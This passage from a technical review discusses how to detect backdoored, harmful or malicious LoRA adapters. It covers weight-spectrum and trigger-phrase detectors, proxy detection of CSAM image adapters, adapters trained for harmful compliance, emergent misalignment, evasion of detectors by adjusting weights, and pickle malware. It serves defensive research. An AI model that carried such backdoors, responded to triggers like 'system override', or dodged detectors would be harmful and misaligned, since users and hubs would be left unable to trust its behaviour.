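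The later version, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, avoids the addition by computing the five statistics separately for each of the four matrices. This gives 20 numbers per adapter, which it feeds to logistic regression. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted separate detectors for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model. They tested each detector on another 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters, and none made an error.

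### Which features carry the signal

In the first Llama detector, kurtosis had a weight of 0.452 and the top singular value's share had 0.353, together about 80% of the total. The norm had 0.097, the top singular value 0.056 and entropy 0.042. Entropy may still be informative despite its low weight, because it normally falls as the top singular value's share rises, and logistic regression can give most of the weight to one of two features that carry similar information.

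In the later version, the strongest combination of statistic and matrix differed between the three base models, so a detector that used only the best feature for Llama could do badly on Gemma. This is the main argument for keeping all 20 numbers, even though one or two might be enough for a particular model.

The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of rank. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took four measures of how well benign and poisoned adapters separate, rescaled each from 0 to 1 across the settings they tried, and combined them into a score. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. At layer 21, it was 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16 and 0.75 for rank 32. In the first version of the paper, they had warned that at rank 32 a backdoor could blend into the rest of the update and escape detection, but the score was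 only slightly lower there than at rank 16.

The other layers in the sweep are called "non-finetuned", which suggests that each adapter changed only one layer. If the same is true of the adapters in the main benchmark, they differ from most shared adapters, which change many layers and could spread a backdoor across them. A detector that reads only layer 21 would have less of such a backdoor to find.

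### Reading the payload from the top direction

In the Llama model, the strongest singular direction can sometimes reveal what a backdoor makes the model output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the top output direction of the update to layer 21's output matrix, converted it to token scores, and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACK", or 21 if there was none.

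| Adapters | Average position of the first "HACK" token |
|---|---|
| Benign | 21.0 |
| 1% of training examples poisoned | 20.35 |
| 3% poisoned | 9.59 |
| 5% poisoned | 4.75 |

These averages combine how often a token appeared with how high it ranked, but we can still calculate a minimum for how often it appeared. Even if the token ranked first every time it was listed, an average of 4.75 means it was listed for at least 81% of the adapters. The minimum is 57% at 3% poisoning and only about 3% at 1% poisoning.

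The result supports the idea that this kind of backdoor occupies a strong direction of its own, at least when there are enough poisoned examples. A list of tokens headed by variants of "HACK" is more useful to an inspector than a score, because it shows what to look for when running the model. But the test relied on knowing the payload, and a backdoor that produces the answer "positive" would only put an ordinary word on the list. An inspector should also read the tokens with the lowest scores, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary.

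### What the detectors may have learned to recognise

PEFTGuard's near-perfect scores come from tests in which the training and test adapters contained almost the same backdoor. In the fixed-sentence group for film reviews, for example, the trigger is "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday" and the payload is always "positive". These scores show that PEFTGuard can recognise new copies of a known backdoor. The tests with unfamiliar triggers are closer to the situation Sun and colleagues assume, in which the defender knows neither the trigger nor the adapter's task.

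Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated and tested their detector on the same two kinds of trigger, rare tokens and contextual phrases, so their results can't show how it would handle a kind it wasn't calibrated on. Neither benchmark includes the composite attack from *LoRA-Patch* or its multi-trigger attack, in which any one of three phrases can trigger the hidden behaviour.

Both detectors also need new training data for each base model. PEFTGuard's input has a fixed size, so a model with different dimensions needs a new classifier. Sun and colleagues tried shrinking the inputs to a common size and say that detection remained strong, but they don't report the results and haven't established that the method works on unfamiliar models. The spectral detector needs a new calibration set of 500 adapters for each base model because normal values differ between models. This is manageable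 for a few popular base models but a lot of work for a hub that hosts adapters for hundreds.

Neither detector examines the MLP matrices, so neither can screen an adapter that changes only those. Lelle found the clearest marks of poisoning in the MLP matrices. The average size of their updates was 1.9% to 2.9% larger in poisoned adapters, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for the attention updates.

It is harder to tell whether the detectors recognise backdoors or datasets. In PADBench, the benign and backdoored adapters for film reviews were trained on samples of the same reviews, so a detector can't separate them by subject. However, the benign examples cover a very narrow range. A classifier whose only benign training examples are film-review adapters has no basis for judging a benign adapter that writes code, and might flag it because it is unfamiliar.

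The spectral benchmark's benign adapters come from eight datasets, including general instructions, school maths and programming, but neither version of the paper specifies which datasets were used for the poisoned ones. If most of the poisoned adapters came from one or two datasets, the detector could partly be recognising those datasets rather than the poisoning. A better benchmark would use pairs of adapters trained with the same data, settings and random seed, except that one adapter in each pair would be poisoned.

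One result suggests that PEFTGuard can detect poisoned training even when it hasn't produced a reliable backdoor. The backdoored AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench responded to their trigger only 11.2% of the time on average, yet a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters identified them with 100% accuracy. Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors deliberately, because an adapter that occasionally produces toxic text is still a risk. This sensitivity helps a hub that wants to reject any adapter trained on poisoned data, but a flag doesn't show that the trigger works.

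Researchers could add a control to help determine what PEFTGuard responds to, by training adapters on examples that contain the trigger phrase but have normal answers. The model would see the phrase just as often without learning to misbehave. If PEFTGuard flagged these adapters too, it would be detecting the unusual phrase in the training data rather than the link between the phrase and the attacker's output.

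## Screening for adapters trained for a harmful purpose

An adapter can be dangerous without hiding a trigger. Someone may train it entirely for a prohibited purpose, such as producing illegal images or making a chat model comply with harmful requests, and upload it under an innocent description. Running the adapter on ordinary prompts would soon reveal what it does, but a hub can't test every upload this way, and the law forbids such testing for some kinds of content.

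A backdoor detector looks for signs of something added to an otherwise normal update, but an adapter with a harmful purpose may be made with the same recipe as thousands of others and differ only in its training images. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, tried flagging adapters simply because they differed from the rest. This worked for adapters trained on textures (AUC 0.96) but was no better than chance for adapters trained on faces of known ages (0.49). Recognising what an adapter depicts therefore requires labelled examples.

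### Why labelled examples are missing

For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), those examples are mostly illegal to make or hold. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what US law allows different organisations to do. AI developers and hosting platforms generally may not access CSAM or train on it, though they may receive hashes (digital fingerprints of known files). Reporting hotlines may hold the material and train detectors on it. Only law enforcement may generate it, and police forces might lack the budget or expertise to test models.

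A researcher therefore can't train a few hundred harmful adapters as positive examples, or label downloaded ones by prompting them. Even where the law allows access, the material can traumatise reviewers.

The UK is extending the prohibition to the adapters themselves. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted to create such images. The offence was not in force when the Act became law in April 2026. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, ministers will also be able to permit chosen organisations to hold these models for testing. The government acknowledged in its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, that criminal liability had kept developers from safety-testing their models.

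### Reading the subject from the leading direction

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, avoid harmful material altogether. Their method represents each adapter by its strongest output directions:

1. Compute ΔW for each adapted matrix in the cross-attention layers, where the text prompt influences the image.
2. Keep the leading output direction, u₁, and discard its singular value and input direction.
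3. Fix the signs and join the directions from all the matrices into one list. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 16 matrices give 12,480 numbers.
4. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on these lists.

The reasoning starts from an idealised update, ΔW = γwaᵀ, where a is the input cue that activates the update, w is what the update adds to the output, and γ is its strength. The leading output direction of this matrix is w, whatever the values of γ and a.

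LoRA's starting values also help preserve the output direction. B starts at zero and A at random values A₀, so the first training step, of size η, gives ΔW = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ. The random matrix distorts the cue but leaves w intact. Real updates are more complicated, but the results fit this account. In a test with seven subjects, u₁ had an average AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for the leading input direction and 0.850 for the size of each matrix's update. Adding the second and third output directions raised the AUC only to 0.985.

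### Training on a harmless proxy

Africa and colleagues used age as the closest lawful substitute for the target. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and 657 more on animals, scenes, objects and other harmless subjects. They varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random.

The classifier separated the three age groups with an average AUC of 0.993. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain this result. Across all seven subjects, the AUC was 0.976 and the balanced accuracy, which weights each subject equally, was 76%. Predicting the training settings from u₁ gave AUCs of only 0.43 to 0.55, close to chance. This is good evidence that the classifier wasn't relying on those settings, although the learning rate varied only by a factor of four.

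A hub would mostly run such a detector on adapters that have nothing to do with age. The detector has no "none of these" class, so low confidence has to indicate that an adapter fits none of its three classes. On 627 unrelated adapters, its highest class probability averaged 0.367, barely above the one-third that an even split would give, and never exceeded 0.7. Africa and colleagues call this abstention.

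Simple changes to the weights made little difference to detection. Rescaling an adapter can't affect u₁, which contains only directions, and it left the age AUC at 0.992. So did storing the adapter in 16-bit or 8-bit precision and equalising the sizes of its updates. The AUC fell to 0.990 with 4-bit precision and to 0.985 with added noise as large as the weights. A determined attacker might still evade the detector, since Africa and colleagues found two other evasion methods that were moderately effective, though they withheld the details.

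Some of the signal also remained when the adapters showed the age only after a trigger word. The AUC was 0.83 on average and 0.96 for the child class. The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 0.33, which applies to accuracy, not AUC.

### What the proxy has to assume

Africa and colleagues never tested the detector on a harmful adapter. Using it on one assumes that a direction learned from innocent pictures of children still stands out when the training images are abusive. If the sexual content dominated the update, the age-related direction might no longer be the strongest, and u₁ would not capture it. Keeping several leading directions would reduce this risk.

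To test the proxy, they trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with 10% to 90% children. The detector had been trained only on the two extremes, but its probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of children in the mixture (rank correlation 0.94). Every image was a harmless face, so the experiment doesn't test whether the signal remains detectable when combined with sexual content.

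Two other results suggest transfer could be difficult. A detector trained on birds from one dataset recognised birds from another with an AUC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which dataset it trained on, compared with 0.957 when it trained on both. The age detector's predictions were also uncertain for 100 adapters trained on people without age labels. Africa and colleagues take this as a sign that it responds to age and not to faces in general. But the people in those images have ages too, so the detector may fail on faces from an unfamiliar source.

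A closer but still lawful test would combine age with another strong but harmless attribute. Researchers could train some adapters on paintings of children and others on paintings of adults, all in one distinctive style, and check whether a detector trained on ordinary faces can still distinguish the two groups of adapters.

Even a detector that transferred perfectly would show only that an adapter involves children, so it could flag a picture-book illustrator's adapter as well as a criminal's. A hub would need a second signal for sexual content, which researchers can develop using lawful adult material.

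### Probing activations without making an image

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) tested real CSAM adapters, which they accessed through authorised bodies. They tested 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into the adapted model, runs the usual denoising steps, and records activations in chosen layers. It averages these activations over the steps and over many noise samples, then passes the result to a classifier, without ever decoding an image.

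Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter in cross-validation. Its error rates on other adapters were highest for FLUX.1-dev, where it labelled 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of adult-content adapters as CSAM. Some of the flagged adult-content adapters may have been CSAM adapters.

The samples are small, and finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 85%. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected the other adapters from the hosting site Civitai, but the harmful ones came from a different source, so differences in tools or training habits may have helped the classifier. They describe the results as evidence that the groups are separable under these conditions and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

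They had already found such a shortcut among lawful adapters. On Civitai, adult-content adapters for SDXL had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the rest, and a classifier using only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one using compressed raw weights. When they equalised the update sizes in the test adapters, the raw-weight classifier's AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's AUC rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

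Africa and colleagues compared both methods on harmless adapters:

| Task | u₁, AUC | Gaussian probing, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three age groups | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genera | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two raised the last result to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each method captures information the other misses. The comparison may understate how well Gaussian probing works, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations only from the middle block of the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues needed several layers for the best results.

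The weight-only method takes less compute and carries less risk of generating anything illegal. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to optimise their noise inputs for detection, partly because the search might find inputs that would produce CSAM, and a court could treat the search as showing intent to generate it.

### Predicting harmful compliance in a language model

Language adapters are often screened for what they make the model agree to do. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 rank-8 adapters for the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Many were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. In the table, compliance is the average share of 330 harmful requests that the adapted model carried out, as judged by an automated safety classifier.

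| Group | How Paul made them | Adapters | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | 10 | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO favouring the more harmful answer | 8 | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO favouring the less helpful answer | 6 | 15.3% |
| Steering | Activation directions written into the factors, with no training | 10 | Incoherent output |
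| Pilot | DPO, from an earlier experiment | 4 | Not in the main analysis |

Paul computed the size and shape of each matrix's singular values and the cosine similarity between its leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. Logistic regression on these features separated healthy adapters from the others without error on 11 test adapters. It also distinguished the two kinds of inverted DPO adapter in a test set of five. The direction features had by far the largest weights.

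Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's probability that an adapter was not healthy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Paul acknowledges, the result mainly reflects which group an adapter belongs to. Healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999, so the score was nearly binary. With 10 adapters in one group and 14 in the other, a group label alone could reach a correlation of about 0.85.

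The groups also differ in training method, since every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise DPO, and might flag a DPO adapter trained to be safer. Adding adapters trained by DPO on the uninverted preferences would test this.

Comparing the two inverted groups avoids that problem, but their DPO runs shared a random seed and settings and differed mainly in length. Adapters within a group therefore resemble successive checkpoints of one run, and a random split can place them on both sides.

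Ranking the inverted-harmlessness adapters by update size gave almost the same order as ranking them by compliance (correlation about 0.99). But longer training increased both, so the number of training steps would have predicted compliance nearly as well.

Paul tested only one base model, so it is unknown whether any of these results hold for another. Even on that model, they did not carry over between methods of making adapters. A classifier trained on DPO adapters scored every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. However, the steering adapters produced only gibberish, so a working adapter made in another way might not show the same reversal.

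### What weights add to other evidence

| Evidence | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Description and metadata | Stated purpose, base model, sometimes the training settings | The uploader controls it |
| File hashes | A definite match with a known harmful file | New or modified files don't match |
| Generated outputs | Direct evidence of behaviour | Costly, and illegal for some content |
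| Activations | The model's response, without an output | The model must run for every adapter |
| Weights | A cheap check of every upload | An indirect sign of the behaviour |

Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on one large platform and found detailed training records for only 21%, but 98% of the model cards gave the base model's family. A hub can therefore usually narrow down which detector to use, though a detector for one FLUX model may not work on another. Three families, FLUX, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, accounted for about 91% of the adapters with a known base.

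Testing an adapter's outputs can also mislead. The safety classifier in Paul's experiment marked 99.4% of the steering adapters' gibberish as unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of 300 responses harmful.

### What hubs do now, and what they could do with a flag

According to Kale and colleagues, platforms generally remove harmful models after someone reports them, and those that do screen use measures such as blocking files whose hashes match those of known harmful models. In January 2025 figures from *Safety by Design for Generative AI Progress Reports*, published by the child-safety organisation Thorn, Civitai reported removing 183 models optimised for CSAM after they had been uploaded. Thorn said Civitai still needed to make progress on assessing models before hosting them.

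A hub could use a weight-based flag to delay publication while a reviewer checks the description, the sample images and the uploader's other files. The flag alone shouldn't justify a permanent ban, especially if it comes from an age proxy. For suspected CSAM, the reviewer must not try to confirm the flag by generating images, and should refer the case to a hotline or the police. If a language adapter is flagged for harmful compliance, the hub can usually test it directly on a set of harmful requests.

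Hubs also need a procedure for resolving flags quickly. Under the UK Act, a service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know the file was an image generator of this kind and removes it promptly once it does know. The provision doesn't specify whether an automated flag counts as knowledge.

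## How far a screening result can be trusted

A hub's reviewer can't use a detector's published accuracy alone to judge how likely a flagged adapter is to be harmful. In the main tests of PEFTGuard and the spectral detector, half of the adapters had a backdoor, whereas nearly all uploads to a real hub are presumably benign.

### From an accuracy to a decision

Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of which have a backdoor. Its detector catches 99% of backdoored adapters (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 99 backdoored adapters and 999 benign ones, so only about 9% of its 1,098 flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of backdoored and benign adapters, 99% of its flags would be correct.

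In general, if a share π of adapters have a backdoor, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table gives this share for a recall of 99%.

| Backdoored adapters per 100,000 | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

When backdoors are rare, reducing the false positive rate matters far more than gaining the last percentage point of recall. In the example, perfect recall would add one correct flag, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 wrong ones.

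A flag is useful even though most flags are wrong, because it raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 9%. That justifies a closer look but not a ban. A pass lowers the probability to about 1 in 99,000, but only if the detector's recall is also 99% for the kinds of backdoor that attackers actually upload.

### What a perfect test score allows

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their three spectral detectors on 50 benign adapters and found no false positives. If a detector's actual false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the actual rate could therefore be as high as about 5.8%. On the hub in the example, that rate would produce about 5,800 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

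A researcher would need to screen 299 benign adapters without a false alarm to show, at the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995. The same arithmetic applies to recall, so catching 50 out of 50 poisoned adapters is compatible with a recall as low as 94.2%.

These limits assume that the test adapters are a random sample of those the detector will screen. The 50 benign test adapters all had rank 16 and came from only four datasets, which had also supplied calibration adapters. Uploads to a hub vary much more, so the false positive rate there could exceed 5.8%.

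### A weight statistic that doesn't transfer

Lelle tested whether a detector that works on one base model also works on others. The detector uses a single number, which measures how much the size of the update, adjusted for each matrix's dimensions, varies across the matrices in an adapter. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this variation was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) for four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for 30 poisoned ones.

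The two groups don't overlap, but the gap between them is only about a third as wide as the range of the clean adapters. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean value, so none of the four clean adapters could count as a false positive. For a new clean adapter from the same process, the expected false positive rate is 20%, because each of the five would be equally likely to have the highest value.

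The table shows how the statistic performed elsewhere, along with the average update size.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, variation in update size | AUC, average update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
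| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, the random seed affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), and those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42, whatever the number of poisoned examples. On average, poisoning raised the score by only about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the 1.5B model. The 7B result isn't due to a weak backdoor, since with 15 poisoned examples the trigger worked 96% of the time on the 7B model, compared with 31% on the 1.5B model.

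None of the 19 statistics Lelle computed had an AUC above 0.70 on the 7B adapters. The best one detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. Training more clean adapters would give a better estimate of the false positive rate, but the scores of clean and poisoned adapters would still overlap.

The Llama result is weaker than it looks. A statistic unrelated to poisoning will still separate three adapters perfectly from three others one time in ten, counting both directions. With 19 statistics, one or two could easily do so by luck. Four separated the adapters perfectly, but three of those are closely related because they are all averages of update size. Average update size may well be a real sign of poisoning on Llama, but six adapters are too few to establish it.

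At ranks 8 and 32, the original statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters, but the threshold from rank 16 failed. It caught no backdoors at rank 8, because all six adapters scored below it, and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32, because all six scored above it. Lelle's formula omits the factor α/r, but including it wouldn't help. If α stayed at 16, as the description implies, the factor would double the rank-8 scores and halve the rank-32 scores. This would reverse the order of the three ranks and move their scores further apart.

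### Testing with trigger phrases

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter, whose task is to label prompts as malicious or benign:

1. Take the 60 malicious prompts in the test set.
2. Put each of about 20 phrases in front of every prompt.
3. For each phrase, record the share of prompts that the adapter labels benign.
4. Compute the average of these shares, and the gap between the highest share and the average.
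5. Flag the adapter if the gap exceeds 0.025 or the average exceeds 0.008.

The gap is good for detecting a backdoor that reacts to one or two phrases, while the average helps detect one that reacts to many. An adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples had an average of 0.09 and a gap of 0.44. With 25 examples, the average rose to 0.30 and the gap to 0.70.

Lelle applied the thresholds from the 1.5B model, unchanged, to seven adapters for the 7B model and four for Llama. The thresholds flagged all nine poisoned adapters and neither of the two clean ones. This is good evidence that recall transfers, since even the smallest gap among the nine was 0.17, nearly seven times the threshold. With only two clean adapters, though, the test provides almost no evidence about false positives, because zero out of two is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 78%.

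The gap threshold is probably too low. With 60 prompts, two changed answers on a single phrase produce a gap of about 0.03. One of Lelle's clean adapters, from a later experiment on the 1.5B model, had a gap of 0.031 and would have triggered a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.10 would prevent such false alarms, but recall on the 30 poisoned 1.5B adapters would drop to about 80%.

The method also needs phrases close to the trigger, which are hard to guess. Qwen 1.5B learned to react to "RFC" and Llama to "per", although both were trained on the same poisoned examples, which began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On two of the three Llama adapters, phrases beginning with "per" triggered the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, and other phrases 6% to 10%. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a meaningless control, triggered it at least 85% of the time, apparently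 because Llama's tokeniser splits off "per" at the start. A set of phrases with no RFC citations therefore still detected the Llama backdoors.

The backdoor with the "system override" trigger shows the opposite problem. It worked 67% to 90% of the time on three Qwen adapters. When the test phrases included neither the trigger nor a variant of it, the gaps for these adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter. The average share was a slightly better indicator. It was clearly above the threshold for two of the three adapters and at the threshold for the third.

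Lelle tested only this one labelling task, where it is easy to count how often the adapter gives the attacker's answer. When an adapter generates free text, there is no single wrong answer to count, so a tester would first have to guess what a backdoor might make it produce.

### Using both detectors

The weight statistic doesn't require guessing the trigger, and the phrase test transfers better between models. Lelle combined them by flagging an adapter if either test flagged it. On the 1.5B model, this caught all 30 poisoned adapters even without RFC phrases, including six that the gap or the average had missed. On the 7B model, the weight statistic added nothing to the phrase test.

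Rejecting an adapter if either test is positive raises recall, but the combined false positive rate is nearly the sum of the two tests' rates. This suits a user who wants to load a few adapters and doesn't mind rejecting some good ones. A hub with 100,000 adapters might instead run the tests in sequence, starting with the weight statistic, which takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. Testing 21 phrases with each of 60 prompts requires 1,260 runs of the model per adapter.

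A second test with the same 99% recall and 1% false positive rate would reduce the 1,098 flags in the example to about 98 correct and 10 wrong, if its errors were independent of the first test's. The share of correct flags would rise from 9% to 91%. In practice, the errors might not be independent, because both tests might flag the same unusual but harmless adapters. The phrase test can also miss a real backdoor if none of its phrases is close to the trigger, so an adapter that the weight statistic flags should stay under review even if no phrase affects it.

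The two methods also measure different things. Qwen 1.5B adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples all had higher weight scores than every clean adapter in the original group, yet their trigger worked at most 1.7% of the time, no more often than on a clean adapter. The five-example adapter tested clean on the phrase test. That result is correct for someone who cares only about what the adapter does, but a hub that wants to reject any adapter trained on poisoned data would prefer the weight statistic.

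### Recalibrating for a new base model

Lelle recommends recalibrating the weight detector for each base model and rank. A careful procedure would be:

1. Read the base model, rank, α and adapted matrices from the configuration file, and treat each combination separately.
2. Train clean adapters with different seeds, datasets, learning rates and numbers of steps. Lelle's clean adapters for a given model and rank differed only in their seed.
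3. Train backdoored adapters with several triggers, payloads and numbers of poisoned examples.
4. Use some of the adapters to choose the statistic, the direction that indicates a backdoor, and the threshold.
5. Measure recall and the false positive rate on the others.

Setting the threshold at the highest score among n clean adapters gives an expected false positive rate of 1/(n + 1). Four adapters give 20%, and it takes 99 to reach 1%. If changing the seed shifts a clean adapter's score more than poisoning does, as on the 7B model, recalibrating the threshold won't help and the inspector needs another statistic.

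The direction of a screening score needs checking because it can reverse. Lelle tried STRIP, an older method that adds random text to the input and treats unusually stable answers as a sign of a backdoor. In a sample of six adapters, the clean ones all gave more stable answers than the backdoored ones, so STRIP had an AUC of zero.

### Unfamiliar backdoors

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on the test that Sun and colleagues had used for PEFTGuard. They trained each detector on one kind of trigger in PADBench's news adapters and tested it on the others. On unfamiliar triggers, PEFTGuard's AUC averaged 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the new detector, Z-PEFT. Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics from the singular values for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and feeds them to logistic regression.

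The spectral detector did much worse, with AUCs between about 0.37 and 0.64. It was close to chance even when the training and test adapters had the same kind of trigger, so unfamiliar triggers can't fully explain the result. Pitzalis and colleagues used an earlier version with five statistics from one layer, and PADBench supplies only query and value matrices, so the later version with 20 statistics might do better. Even so, a detector that had near-perfect results on its creators' adapters failed on a collection made by others.

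A detector with a good AUC also needs a threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated accuracy with the threshold set so that the number of flagged adapters equals the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a hub doesn't know how many of its adapters are backdoored, so it should expect lower accuracy.

Attacks and defences also transfer poorly in other parts of fine-tuning. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them under the same conditions. They found that a defence designed for one stage, such as before or during training, rarely works against attacks from another, and that its effect depends on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. Harmless training examples can also weaken a chat model's safety behaviour, they found, so an adapter trained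 on such examples could pass a perfect backdoor detector and still make the model less safe.

### Attackers who know the detector

All the recall figures so far come from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues also tested PEFTGuard against an attacker who has trained a copy of it on the same data and adjusts a backdoored adapter's weights to evade it. The strongest adjustments got every adapter past PEFTGuard but made the backdoors much less reliable, and Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to sacrifice a lot to evade detection. Their results for milder adjustments suggest that the attacker can sacrifice less, since most of those adapters escaped detection, kept their accuracy on ordinary inputs, and still had backdoors that usually worked.

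Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade their detector, and they call robustness to evasion an open problem. Lelle concedes that someone who knows the common test phrases could choose a trigger unlike any of them. A hub can make evasion harder by keeping its trained detector and test phrases private and changing them regularly. This would not stop an attacker who trains a similar detector on public data such as PADBench.

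Passing the screen is therefore weak evidence that an adapter from a capable attacker has no backdoor. The 1 in 99,000 figure from the first example applies only to backdoors like those in the benchmark.

### Checking adapters one at a time

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters that each pass inspection can still be harmful in combination. Approval should apply to the full set of adapters a user will run together, and adding or replacing one should trigger a new check. A hub can't check every combination in advance, because 100,000 adapters form about 5 billion pairs, before counting larger sets. The user who combines adapters therefore has to test the resulting model.

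### Malicious files and malicious behaviour

An adapter file can also harm the computer that opens it. Some weight files use pickle, a Python format that can run code while loading. This code can steal passwords even if the weights are harmless. The weights can also contain a backdoor when the file has no code in it.

Researchers have found malicious code in files on public hubs. According to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), the security firm Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Another firm, JFrog, found more than 100 models that could run arbitrary code. Protect AI's figure includes merely suspicious findings, so it isn't a count of confirmed attacks.

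*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository with two files labelled as LoRA weights. When Ali loaded them in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, collected environment variables (which often contain passwords and access keys) and connected to outside servers. The repository's name suggested a test, but Ali judged the behaviour consistent with malicious activity. The files were already flagged as unsafe but still publicly available when Ali reported the case in May 2026.

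The file check has to come before the weight analysis, because opening a pickle file to compute the singular values of its weights can run code inside the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only arrays of numbers and a plain description of them, but it does not protect against a learned backdoor.

Adapters made for a prohibited purpose are in circulation, since Suriyakumar and colleagues tested 126 real CSAM adapters. Studies on detecting hidden triggers, however, rely on backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. These experiments show that such attacks work, but not how many uploads contain one, so the figure of 100 in 100,000 is only an assumption. A hub could try to estimate its own figure by investigating a random sample of flagged uploads in depth, but the result would probably be too low, because reviewers can easily miss a trigger.

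## Testing that the adapter causes the behaviour

A high screening score means that an adapter's weights resemble those of adapters with a known problem. The resemblance may come from something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as a training setting. To establish a cause, an inspector has to change the adapter, first as a whole and then in parts, and see how the output changes.

### Switching the adapter on and off

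The simplest test is to run the same prompts with the adapter loaded and with it detached, keeping the system prompt, sampling settings and numerical precision the same. If the behaviour is equally common in both runs, it comes from the base model or the prompts rather than the adapter.

The choice of prompts can determine the test's result. A well-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on harmful data from twelve combinations of a topic (medicine, finance or sport) and a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. A tester who only asked a model with a bad-advice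 adapter to summarise articles might therefore see little difference between its answers with the adapter on and off. Some prompts, such as a request to summarise a passage of mathematics, also give a model little opportunity to answer harmfully.

If sampling is random, each prompt needs several answers, but answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) collected 16 answers to each of nine prompts and estimated their uncertainty by resampling the prompts rather than the 144 answers.

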